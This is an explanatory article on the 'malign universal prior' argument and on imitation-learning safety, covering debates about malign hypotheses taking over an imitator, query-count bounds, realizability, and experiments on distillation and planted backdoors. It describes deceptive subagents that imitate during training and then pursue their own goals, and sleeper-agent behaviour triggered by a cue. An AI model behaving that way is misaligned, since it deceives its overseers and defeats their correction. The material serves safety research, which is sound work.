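Reasoners inside a computable universe cannot calculate an uncomputable prior, but to influence it they must know enough about it to choose which cells to control and which decisions to target. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, says the argument had never made sense to him. He thinks it requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. He allows that such a gap might exist but doesn't think anyone has shown it does.

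A reply to nostalgebraist's post argues that gaps like this are very common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. A simple case supports the reply. Anyone can tell that a long string of zeros has a high universal probability without calculating the prior, because a very short program prints it. But predicting what a particular person will ask a particular predictor in another universe is much harder, and the general point about algorithms doesn't show that the reasoners could do it.

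They would also have to agree on what to do, or at least not cancel one another out, as might happen if 100 civilizations wanted 100 different outcomes. Xu suggests that each could instead try to exert influence with 1% probability, so that each gets a hundredth of the benefit on average. This works if all follow such a rule, but any one would gain by trying more often, so the solution assumes that they cooperate without communicating.

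Vlad Mikulik doubts that the reasoners would have any reason to spend resources on influencing the universal prior. Nobody can calculate it, so nobody will base a decision on it, and the reasoners should realize this. He grants that in so large a collection of universes, some reasoners might try anyway by mistake.

### Charging for running time

The universal prior gives a vast simulation the same weight as any other program of its length. A speed prior removes this advantage by penalizing running time. A simple version gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps the weight

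2^(−ℓ) / t,

which is equivalent to adding log₂ t bits to its length. If life and civilization take 10⁵⁰ steps to appear in the reasoners' universe, the malign hypothesis pays an extra 166 bits, more than all the savings estimated above.

The honest hypothesis receives a similar penalty if it simulates our universe from the beginning. A speed prior therefore favors shortcuts, such as a program that models Vera's habits directly and contains no physics. Such a program is closer to what people want from an imitator.

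*Some problems with making induction benign* doubts that the penalty would be enough. A program doesn't need to simulate the aliens step by step if it can reason about them in the abstract, as the post does in a few paragraphs. Such reasoning could be short and fast. One reader objected that the program would still have to work out which message the aliens would send, while a program that ignored them could skip this step. This objection is good if the shortcut for predicting Vera takes little computation, but weaker if good predictions of her already require general reasoning, because the program could then apply the same reasoning to the aliens with little extra computation.

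LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, also includes one by Evan Hubinger on whether even the smallest circuits for a task could be deceptive. He starts from the fact that a fast way to solve a problem may be to search for a second program and then run it. Requiring the second program to waste no time could slow the search, so the fastest method overall might use one that does some unnecessary computation, which could serve other goals.

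### Real learners

Charlie Steiner accepts that the universal prior is malign but titled his post "It's not a big deal". These hypotheses are far from anything a computer could run, as some of his numbers show. A person takes in about 10¹⁶ bits of sensory data in 80 years, while the Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons. A program that listed the state of every electron would be far longer than the data it had to explain. The physical hypothesis therefore has to simulate the entire universe, whose laws and starting state may be much simpler to describe than the Earth.

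No real learner could run that simulation or the reasoners' universe. One commenter on Xu's post estimated that if every atom in the universe checked one program per Planck time, the shortest meaningful unit of time, until the heat death of the universe, the search would cover all programs of up to about 800 bits. Xu's 128-bit universe is well within this range, but checking it would take far longer than one Planck time, because it would have to run until civilizations appeared.

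Christiano has applied a similar argument to neural networks, the learners that developers use. Training might favor a network that reasons about the world in pursuit of some simple goal if that network has a compact description. *Some problems with making induction benign* says that neural networks without weight sharing probably avoid this problem, because every step of their computation needs its own parameters. Networks that reuse weights can repeat a computation without adding parameters, and a large enough convolutional network could run the Game of Life. As Foster and colleagues observed, most networks that imitate people share weights, so this reason for safety doesn't apply to them.

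A network with goals is a much more plausible result of training than one that serves simulators in another universe. Wyeth still has many reservations about the original argument, which requires a simple universe whose inhabitants can control their surroundings, care about other universes and predict the important decisions in them. Even if such a universe exists, he argues, its inhabitants' hypothesis wouldn't have a drastic advantage at the start and would lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

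### What kind of claims these are

Mathematicians could settle some of the premises. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so if a computer program can reason at all, some starting pattern contains a reasoner. Whether reasoners would also evolve from a short, simple pattern is closer to an empirical question, and researchers could study the early stages of that evolution in simulations. For some simplified prior, mathematicians might be able to prove whether such beings could find algorithmic shortcuts for predicting other universes.

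Comparing program lengths is a mathematical question once someone fixes the universal computer and the data. It is still very hard, because a working program only gives an upper bound on the number of bits a hypothesis needs, and no general method can prove that no shorter program exists. Calculating A is even harder, since it requires adding up the weight of all the data that matter to anyone. A theorem that assumed values for A, P′ and C would be more realistic, and would at least show whether the steps from those values to the takeover are valid.

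The premise about motives is partly philosophical. It depends on whether reasoners who care about anything would care about universes they can never visit, and whether they would act on a connection that exists only through someone else's calculation. Another philosophical question is how a learner should respond if most copies of its situation are in simulations. If it should believe that it is probably in one, the malign hypotheses are part of a correct picture of the world, and excluding them from the prior would make the prior less accurate. Otherwise, the prior contains an error that developers have to remove before they rely on it.

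## Arguments about what malign hypotheses could do to an imitator

Nobody knows how much prior weight malign hypotheses would have, so it matters what they could do if they had a lot. The conservative imitator asks the demonstrator for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. A hypothesis that turns harmful should therefore trigger a request for help, as long as the true policy is still among the leading hypotheses. Michael Cohen presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, posted on the Alignment Forum in February 2021, and much of the discussion was about how many requests this protection would require.

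### One question per hypothesis

Paul Christiano raised a hard case. In the Vera version, there are N equally likely hypotheses about her, one true and the rest malign. She always does the same thing in the same situation. The assistant faces N decisions, and a wrong choice in any of them could be catastrophic.

1. On one decision, all the malign hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true one predicts what Vera would do. The assistant doesn't know in advance which decision this is.
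2. On each of the other decisions, a single malign hypothesis is wrong and all the rest are right. It is a different one each time.
3. On every decision, then, N − 1 hypotheses agree and one dissents. The assistant can't tell whether the dissenter is malign or true, so it has to ask.

Most answers eliminate only one hypothesis. Vera's answer on the special decision eliminates all the malign hypotheses at once, so the questions stop there, but the assistant still needs about N/2 questions on average. Since the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 1/N, the number of questions grows as 1/w. A million hypotheses would take about 500,000 questions.

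A learner that always followed the majority would make only one mistake in the whole series. That mistake would be the catastrophe, even though a single mistake is well within an error bound that grows as log(1/w).

### How quickly wrong hypotheses disappear

Christiano guessed that the prior weight w of the true hypothesis about a human is below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴, which would make it impossible to ask 1/w questions. Cohen accepted the example but thought it was preposterous as a picture of learning as a whole. Most wrong hypotheses are wrong in ordinary ways, and he expected a single paragraph of text to rule out at least half of those that start with more weight than the true one. As long as new text keeps ruling out hypotheses at this rate, the amount of data needed grows only with log(1/w). If that stops, the remaining hypotheses can all predict the human well, and some are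 malign, making errors on purpose. The number of questions then depends on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight.

Suppose Vera's policy has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. If each letter halves the weight of the ordinary wrong hypotheses, about 1,000 letters reduce it to the weight of Vera's policy. The malign hypotheses still have 1,024 times the weight of her policy, so Christiano's example would require around a thousand further questions instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

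Christiano was not convinced that the ratio would be so small. If a model of a human takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. That is a difference of only one part in ten billion, but each extra bit doubles the ratio, so 100 bits would make it about 10³⁰. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter, since the part of a malign hypothesis that predicts the human should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. An honest learner might be able to use the same compression, but he thought that showing this was most of the problem.

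They also disagreed about whether malign hypotheses would spread out their errors, as the example requires. Spreading them out would use up the human's patience, which helps every malign hypothesis. But a hypothesis that errs early is caught and gains nothing, so Cohen saw no reason for any of them to go first. If many err on the same decision, one answer from the human refutes them all. Christiano countered that if the human will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, they should manage at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't ration its questions in advance, so any deviation triggers a question. This holds only while Vera keeps answering and the developer never raises α, the threshold for staying in the top set, to reduce the interruptions.

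Koen Holtman gives an example of the harm that can result from setting the threshold α too high. There are ten billion equally likely hypotheses and α is 10⁻⁴, so the top set holds only 10,000 of them and has a one in a million chance of including the truth. If the truth is left out and all the other hypotheses turn harmful at the same moment, the imitator kills its operator without asking. Its later questions get no response, which it records as the demonstrator choosing to do nothing, and it ends up with hypotheses that predict inaction. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every hypothesis stays in the set and the imitator asks in time.

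### A voting rule

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs far fewer questions when malign hypotheses are rare. The developer has to know two numbers:

- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The rule discards every hypothesis with less weight than this.
- ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the malign hypotheses.

There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far and now predict 0, and let p₁ be the corresponding weight for 1. The assistant takes action 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or p₁ = 0, and action 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε or p₀ = 0. Otherwise it asks.

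The malign hypotheses can add at most ε to the winning side. If the lead is larger than ε, the same action would have won without them.

The assistant asks only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε. While the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of it. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, the surviving weight is down to roughly ε. From then on, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which can happen at most about ε/δ times. The total is therefore of order

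log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2⁻⁹⁰ and δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 90 + 1,024, or 1,114 questions. A count proportional to 1/δ would be about 10³⁰. The rule doesn't help in Christiano's example, where nearly all the weight is malign and ε/δ is close to N.

Kosoy regarded the restriction to two actions and deterministic hypotheses as a technicality. For a human whose choices vary, Christiano expected the number of questions to rise to about ε²/δ², or about a million in the numerical example, because malign behavior could then consist of small shifts in probability. Cohen was slightly more wary of the extension, since small probabilities of error can still add up to an infinite total.

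The safety assumptions matter more. The true hypothesis must have a weight of at least δ, so the rule assumes realizability, and Kosoy conceded that neither δ nor ε is easy to determine. Asking must never be more dangerous than acting. Any predictor built only from non-malign hypotheses must also be safe. This is doubtful because harmless hypotheses can be dangerous in combination, as Kosoy pointed out in an earlier comment. For example, under one hypothesis Vera gives a contractor access to an empty folder, and under another she keeps confidential files in that folder, which nobody else can open. An assistant that gives the contractor access and also puts the files in the folder has leaked them.

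Christiano agreed that the rule settled the number of questions for deterministic humans, but he still had three worries. One was that the ratio ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At one question a second, that many questions would take about 4 × 10²² years. Kosoy hoped to keep the ratio down with a better prior, which would combine simple laws of physics with possibly long but easily computed rules for reading data. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

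He also worried about computation, because efficient learners probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, and running all the relevant ones could multiply the computation by ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training several neural networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Evan Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so they might all be wrong at the same time. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell call it an open question how to approximate this kind of imitator with a reasonable amount of computation, and note that no state-of-the-art language model works this way.

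Christiano also worried about whether waiting for an answer is safe. Vera can reply to a client tomorrow, but if many assistants have the same doubt, they may all stop at once in the middle of something urgent.

### Capture without realizability

An exchange between Hubinger and Kosoy in the same discussion ended with the realizability assumption. Kosoy proposed training a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a simple prior, so that a malign predictor could not tell training from real use. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would find a way to tell, for example by waiting for news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a number far too large for present computers to factor. Kosoy answered that under realizability the real world is just another draw from the same prior, so nothing distinguishes it from the training worlds. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty then lay in the realizability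 assumption, and seriously questioned whether it applies in practice.

The rest of this subsection is analysis original to this reference. A malign hypothesis can't reliably predict Vera better than the true policy does. But if the class doesn't contain the true policy, the malign hypothesis only has to predict better than the best honest approximation, which it can do by modeling Vera more accurately.

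Hubinger's toy model from the discussion suggests how a class could contain such a hypothesis. In it, two programs are built around the same general reasoner. The honest program's goal is to reply as Vera would. The malign program has a simple, unrelated goal and imitates Vera only as a means to it. The programs differ in length by about as much as their goals do. If the reasoner takes 900 bits, the first goal 200 and the second 20, then a class limited to 1,000 bits contains the malign program but not the honest one.

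Vera's rule is to telephone before she accepts a new bank account. The best honest hypothesis, ν, lacks the rule and gives probability 0.001 to her holding the reply. A malign hypothesis, m, includes the rule. Both match her exactly on all other mail. Suppose m starts with 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of ν, and α is 10⁻¹⁴.

1. Both hypotheses are in the top set, because 2⁻⁴⁰ is about 10⁻¹², which is more than α.
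2. When a supplier writes about a changed account, they disagree, so the imitator almost always asks. Vera holds the reply, and the odds on m rise by a factor of 1,000.
3. After five such answers, m has more weight than ν. After nine, ν drops out of the top set.
4. With only m left, the imitator stops asking. It follows m from then on, even when m turns harmful.

This takes about 62,000 letters, and during that time the assistant appears to be improving because it has stopped confirming fraudulent accounts. Old mail containing nine such letters would have the same effect before the assistant sent anything. A smaller α only delays the capture, which takes 38 answers with α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

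The mixture bound doesn't exclude this, since it only limits the mixture's log loss to at most a constant more than ν's. After a million letters, ν has accumulated about 1,000 nats of log loss on changed accounts. A harmful prediction that gives Vera's actual reply a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats, so the bound allows about 72 such predictions. That number keeps growing, whereas it would stay fixed if ν were exactly right.

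The earlier comparison with a stand-in who follows ν doesn't help here, because Vera and the stand-in differ by 0.999 on these letters. The comparison can limit the risk of capture when ν is close to Vera on every question. The variant with a fixed limit c on the probability ratio between Vera's policy and ν can also limit that risk, because the chance that ν ever drops out is then at most c · α/w(ν). In the bank example, however, each of these letters multiplies c by 1,000.

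Guarantees that compare the learned policy with the closest one don't help either. Suppose the best honest policy is at squared Hellinger distance 0.01 from Vera. A policy that matches Vera except that it does something terrible in one thread in 200, chosen at random, is at a squared distance of about 0.005. Even the ρ-estimator could choose this policy without violating its guarantee.

Kosoy's rule fails too, but only because it acts when p₁ = 0 or p₀ = 0. The rule removes each hypothesis at its first mistake, so if the true hypothesis isn't in the class, all the honest ones may eventually be removed. The remaining malign ones can then agree on a harmful action, and the assistant takes it without asking. Without that provision, the assistant acts only on a lead of more than ε, which malign hypotheses can't produce alone. This rules out capture even without realizability, provided ε is right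 and the honest hypotheses are safe to follow. But once the surviving weight falls to ε, the assistant must ask about every action from then on.

An honest counterpart to m would be a less demanding safeguard. It makes the same predictions as m until m turns harmful, and then goes on predicting Vera as well as before. Until then the two gain and lose weight together, however wrong both are about her. A counterpart that starts with a thousandth of m's weight is still in the top set when m turns harmful, and their disagreement prompts a question. The class can therefore omit Vera's policy if, for any malign hypothesis that might gain the most weight, it contains an honest counterpart with more than a share α of the total weight when that hypothesis turns harmful. The 1,000-bit class has no such counterpart, because the honest program is 1,100 bits long.

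### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that gained such control and then accepted extinction would be an extremely poor copy of any human, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. They conclude that arguments to the contrary need to be unusually rigorous.

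This argument assigns the burden of proof reasonably, but its premise that the copy will be good is close to assuming approximate realizability. An imitator can also match people for a million letters and become easy to distinguish from them only on the next one, when it is too late. The record also contains hardly any examples of what people do when they could take control of everything, so it provides little direct evidence about that case.

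Not all demonstrators are like Vera, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a language model learns to continue text by every type of person in its training data, including malicious ones. Even a perfect copy of that whole population would be less reassuring than a copy of Vera.

Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments for danger. They call Christiano's argument about reasoners in other universes the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him his experiences. They reply that a hypothesis could sample directly from the important worlds that the reasoners hope to exploit, which resembles the earlier point about building the anthropic update into the honest program. They think this would be simpler than describing beings who do the sampling, and who must also be willing to use the resources it takes without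 ever learning whether it worked. Describing the beings also doesn't remove the need to locate the data within a world, because the beings have to pick the right location too.

This reply works only if the class contains an honest counterpart to the malign hypothesis, though it need not contain the exact truth. The universal prior certainly includes such a counterpart, but the earlier comparison of program lengths did not settle whether it would outweigh the malign hypothesis.

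Another argument, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might therefore learn the optimal version, which could involve seizing control to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor must fit all its data, and that it would be cumbersome to describe people as human in most situations and optimal in a few. Even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure the paper is good.

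Their answer works best when the hypothesis class can represent the ways people fall short of optimal. Suppose Vera's calendar is nearly optimal, and the class contains only a perfect scheduler with occasional random slips and a scheduler that picks times at random. The perfect scheduler fits best and is harmless while it can only move meetings, but Vera's record gives no evidence of how it would behave with more power. If drastic actions had been available to Vera all along, her failure to take them would count against the perfect scheduler even without realizability, as long as some other hypothesis fit better.

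The deceptive alignment argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In the version for imitators, training produces a network that contains a goal-directed subagent. The subagent understands that it is in training and imitates people so that training won't alter it, then pursues its own goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger holds that the argument applies to any training method.

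Part of their rebuttal is that training favors a subagent only for helping the network predict, so the subagent has no need to model a world that continues after the next update, or to identify itself with a particular computer on Earth. This is a claim about which beliefs are simplest. It doesn't depend on realizability, but it could be wrong for a particular network.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would remove the subagent. The network must already contain a part that computes what a human would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so further training should gradually remove the subagent. They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture. For example, if both parts share the same parameters, the subagent is harder to separate from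 the imitation, though Cohen and Hutter expect that training would still tend to remove it.

A class that is too small could matter here. If a network has no room for a separate model of Vera, the subagent may improve its predictions by deciding which aspects of her situation to reason about, and training would then strengthen the subagent. Cohen and Hutter consider a subagent like this in their reply to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. They don't claim that training would remove it, and rely instead on the point about its beliefs. It has only ever observed its choices affecting the network's own computation, so the simplest account of those choices gives it no reason to act on the outside world.

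## Experiments with students that cannot represent their teacher

Nobody can check whether Vera's policy is in a network's hypothesis class, so experimenters build the demonstrator themselves. If they create the teacher by further training a copy of the student's network, the student can represent it exactly, because the two differ only in their weights. They can then substitute a teacher from outside the class, or use a smaller student, and see what changes.

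### A teacher made from the student

Zhang and colleagues did this with small language models on three kinds of mathematics problem. In Countdown, the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). GSM8K consists of school word problems. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 harder problems, and for this set the models were tested on separate competition questions.

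For each task, they first trained a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and used the trained model as the teacher. The student was the same model before this training, and they taught it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning on the teacher's written solutions. On-policy distillation is an online method in which the student writes its own solutions and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them.

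On two of the tasks, they also fine-tuned students on solutions from an outside source.

| Task | Student | Training problems | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 327,680 | Reference solutions |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, after practice on other worked solutions | about 7,470 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 40,000 | None |

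When the teacher came from the student's own family, fine-tuning matched the teacher's accuracy on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster. The horizon-free theorem of Foster and colleagues would suggest this for a realizable teacher. With teachers from outside the family, fine-tuning left the student well short of the teacher's accuracy. One of these teachers, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, solves over 95% of GSM8K.

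Students trained on outside sources also did worse on problems unlike those in their training. Zhang and colleagues tested the Countdown students on harder puzzles, with inputs up to 125 and targets up to 300 instead of 100 for both. Students of the home-grown teacher again did about as well as the teacher, while those trained on reference solutions did much worse. After GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.5 points with the home-grown teacher and by more than 2 points with DeepSeek. The same fine-tuning procedure thus caused much more forgetting with DeepSeek as the teacher, whereas earlier studies had attributed such forgetting to fine-tuning itself.

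These results partly confound realizability with how similar the teacher's solutions are to the student's own. The home-grown teacher started from the student's weights, and its reinforcement learning included a small penalty for moving away from them, so its solutions probably read much like the student's. DeepSeek's solutions come from a much more capable model with a different style. The experiment lacks a teacher with the student's architecture but a different training history, which would be realizable but still unfamiliar. The forgetting, in particular, could reflect how far the student had to move.

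Zhang and colleagues also didn't try on-policy distillation with the outside sources. Their experiment shows that interaction adds little when the student can represent the teacher. They base the claim that interaction helps when the student can't on others' earlier work distilling large models into small ones.

### Noise can look like misspecification

By contrast, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* starts from practitioners' reports that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when a teacher trained by reinforcement learning has the same architecture as the student. The paper attributes this to noise in the teacher and tests the idea on two tasks.

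In one task, a model adds 31 numbers modulo 7, which means it keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. The experimenters corrupt the teacher with probability 0 or 0.2. The other task is GSM8K, where they sample the teacher at a temperature of 1 or 4. A higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities, so unlikely words come up more often.

The online methods did about as well as fine-tuning with the cleaner teachers, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. They did much better than fine-tuning with the noisy teachers, especially a variant called NAIL. In NAIL, the student writes its practice answers the way it will write in actual use, for example by always choosing the most probable word.

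Fine-tuning on a noisy teacher suffers because, as with Vera's slips, almost every long demonstration contains errors. But the noisy teacher can still be in the student's class. For example, a network can represent its own behavior at temperature 4 exactly if the weights of its last layer are divided by 4. So when fine-tuning falls short, a developer can't conclude that the student was too small, because the demonstrations may have contained too many errors.

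### Different text, similar scores

A student can differ greatly from its teacher and still score nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, which they list at 692 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Each model gave 840 responses, 14 to each of the 60 questions in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students.

| Measure | Gap between teacher and student, in percentage points |
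|---|---|
| Response lengths, grouped into ranges of 5,000 tokens (total variation) | 30.0 |
| How often responses use "wait" | 29.1 |
| How often responses use "thus" | 24.9 |
| How often responses use "maybe" | 23.3 |
| How often responses use "alternatively" | 6.2 |
| Correct answers | 5.5 |

The gaps in length and wording are lower bounds on the total variation distance between the models, since two responses can have the same length but differ in other ways. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap in length, because two identical models whose responses fell evenly into ten length ranges would show a gap of about 6 points in samples of this size.

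A guarantee based on total variation would thus have to allow a drop of at least 30 points, although accuracy fell by only 5.5. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, such a guarantee can greatly overstate the drop in one score. But these two models do differ by 30 points on other scores, such as one that rewards certain lengths.

How much a small student gains also depends on the teacher. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average AIME score was 25.0% before training. It rose to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged over three runs.

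They used these runs to test their condition for a useful teacher, which is roughly that any student the teacher rates highly must also earn reward. They saved the student every ten steps, which gave 162 versions, and sampled 600 AIME responses from each. Among versions that a teacher rated about equally, they estimated how far the reward could fall below the best. The estimate was smaller for Skywork however strictly they defined "about equally".

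This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. It covers only two teachers, and the versions used for the estimate came from the same training runs whose results the estimate is supposed to explain. Skywork may also just be better at mathematics.

### Blocked corridors and different bodies

Similar problems had appeared earlier in work on driving. In 2018, researchers at Waymo reported that behavior cloning on 30 million examples of human driving was not enough for complex traffic, and they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described causal confusion, in which giving a student inputs it lacked makes it a worse imitator. In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and a student that sees the light can learn to brake in response to it instead of the road.

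Espinosa-Dice and colleagues created misspecification in simulated robots in three ways:

- **A wall.** A four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The expert takes the upper corridor and earns a reward of 1.0. A wall blocks that corridor for the student, which can earn at most 0.9 by taking the lower one.
- **A time limit.** The student's attempt ends after 50 steps, before it can reach the second half of the maze.
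- **A different body.** The student's humanoid has a right thigh 50% larger than the expert's, and its left knee moves between −100 and 50 degrees instead of −160 and −2. A four-legged student has leg parts 38% larger than the expert's.

These changes alter the effects of the student's actions. The student's network might still be able to represent the expert's policy, but following that policy would lead the student into the wall.

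The experiments compared behavior cloning with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which differ only in where the student's practice attempts begin. MM always starts them at the normal starting point, FILTER starts them from situations in the expert's record, and GUITAR, the paper's own method, starts them from situations that a good policy with the student's limitations would reach.

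Behavior cloning did poorly throughout. Over ten runs with the wall, GUITAR was the only one of the three interactive methods that solved the maze. With the time limit, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. With the different bodies, it learned faster than MM, and FILTER couldn't be used because the student's body can't take up the expert's positions.

However, GUITAR had considerable help in the wall experiment, where its starting situations came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning to solve the student's own maze. One cloning baseline was trained on that policy's data mixed with the expert's, but none was trained on the policy's data alone. A developer who already had such a policy might not need to imitate the expert.

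The experimenters also had to decide which part of the expert's behavior mattered. In the walled maze, the learned scoring rule used only the robot's horizontal position, so it could reward progress toward the goal without penalizing a route different from the expert's. That was sensible for a maze, but a similar choice for Vera's mail could leave out one of her precautions.

### Shrinking the student

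*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* varies the width of the student's network. The expert has two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the students also have two hidden layers, each with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. For balancing a pole on a cart, one of the four tasks, a standard network of this shape has about 4,600 parameters at width 64 and 22 at width 2.

Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods had ten rounds in which the expert labeled the student's own trajectories. The results are averages over 50 runs. At full width, behavior cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks, and both got worse as the student shrank. OVI, the interactive method that learns how good each action is instead of which one the expert would take, did best overall and still performed well at width 2. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally deteriorated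 faster than OVI.

This is the most direct test of class size in these studies, since only the network changes while the expert and the task stay the same. It also shows that querying the expert isn't enough by itself, because DAgger does that too. But narrow networks can be harder to train, so some of the decline may be optimization error. The experimenters also ran a simplified version of OVI that uses one policy for all steps, while the theorem covers a version that learns a separate policy for each step.

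### When the expert sees more

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied students limited by missing information rather than by size. In their simulations of walking robots (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid), the expert sees the robot's exact state, including its speed, while the student normally sees only the last three observations.

To test whether errors compound, they varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs at each length. They divided the student's shortfall by the episode length and by the student's average error in predicting the expert's actions. Without compounding, this ratio should stay level as episodes get longer. It rose strongly for behavior cloning and more weakly for DAgger.

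Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on episode length in similar tasks when the student could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification, more than sampling error, may be the main reason behavior cloning gets worse over long episodes. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing two separate sets of experiments. Giving the same student ten times as many recordings would be a more direct test, because extra data can reduce only the sampling error.

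DAgger reached the best final performance on all three robots when their movements were predictable, and it learned faster than reinforcement learning from the student's observations. Song and colleagues then added random errors to the robots' actions. As these errors grew, reinforcement learning generally overtook DAgger. Giving DAgger a longer memory, of up to four observations, did not help. The errors make earlier observations less informative about the robot's current state, so the student can't infer the state the expert is responding to. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it looks for actions that work well given the student's observations.

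Choosing a different expert can reduce the mismatch. Song and colleagues trained several experts with random noise, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5, and then had students copy them in a setting where the standard deviation was 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise were easier to predict and produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The advantage disappeared when the setting had no noise.

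Their explanation is that the better experts act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses two states. Vera could similarly rely less on her diary while she records demonstrations, for instance by offering a choice of dates instead of accepting or declining at once. Her replies might be slightly worse, but the software could copy them.

### What a task score misses

In all of these recent experiments, the demonstrator was a trained model or a set of reference solutions. Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize one score, and experimenters can sample the model as often as they like. But Vera has many aims she has never written down, and she gets tired of answering. The realizable half of the comparison can't be repeated with her, because it requires a teacher built from the student's own network.

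The experimenters also measured success mainly by correct answers or reward. The MMLU test is a partial exception because it detects damage to abilities outside the training task, but it measures knowledge rather than restraint. A student that solved every GSM8K problem might still forward a confidential file, and GSM8K would not detect this because it gives the student no opportunity to do so.

Even a suitable test would need far more cases. About one in 6,900 of Vera's letters concerns a changed bank account. The AIME comparison used 840 responses per model, and a random sample of 840 letters would have only an 11% chance of including at least one such letter. If none of 840 responses were harmful, the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as one in 280, at 95% confidence.

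Experimenters could deal with this by creating the rare situations on purpose. They could use a large model that always refuses a certain kind of request as the teacher, train students that can and can't represent it, and send each student many requests of that kind. To show with 95% confidence that a student complies with fewer than one in 1,000 of these requests, they would need it to refuse about 3,000 in a row.

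## Experiments on conditional bad behaviour in models trained to imitate

A student can also fail on rare inputs because of something it learned, even if it is large enough to represent its teacher. Researchers can't search the universal prior for reasoners by experiment, but they can test a more modest version of the malign-hypothesis worry: whether a trained imitator can match the human on almost all data and depart only under a rare condition. The simplest test is to give a model such a policy on purpose and see whether it lasts.

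### Planting the behavior

Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained language models on demonstrations in which harmful behavior depended on a cue, such as the year stated in the prompt. According to *SilentCall* (2026), a later study of the same problem in software agents, the behavior persisted through safety training.

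Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Natural Schemers* that, because the demonstrations supplied the bad behavior, the *Sleeper Agents* experiment doesn't show whether it would arise by accident. The experiment also differs from the malign-hypothesis argument, in which the record contains no bad behavior and the bad policy fits it only as well as the true one does. The *Sleeper Agents* training data included the bad behavior, so the conditional policy imitated the data more faithfully than a policy that always behaved well would have.

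### How many corrupted documents it takes

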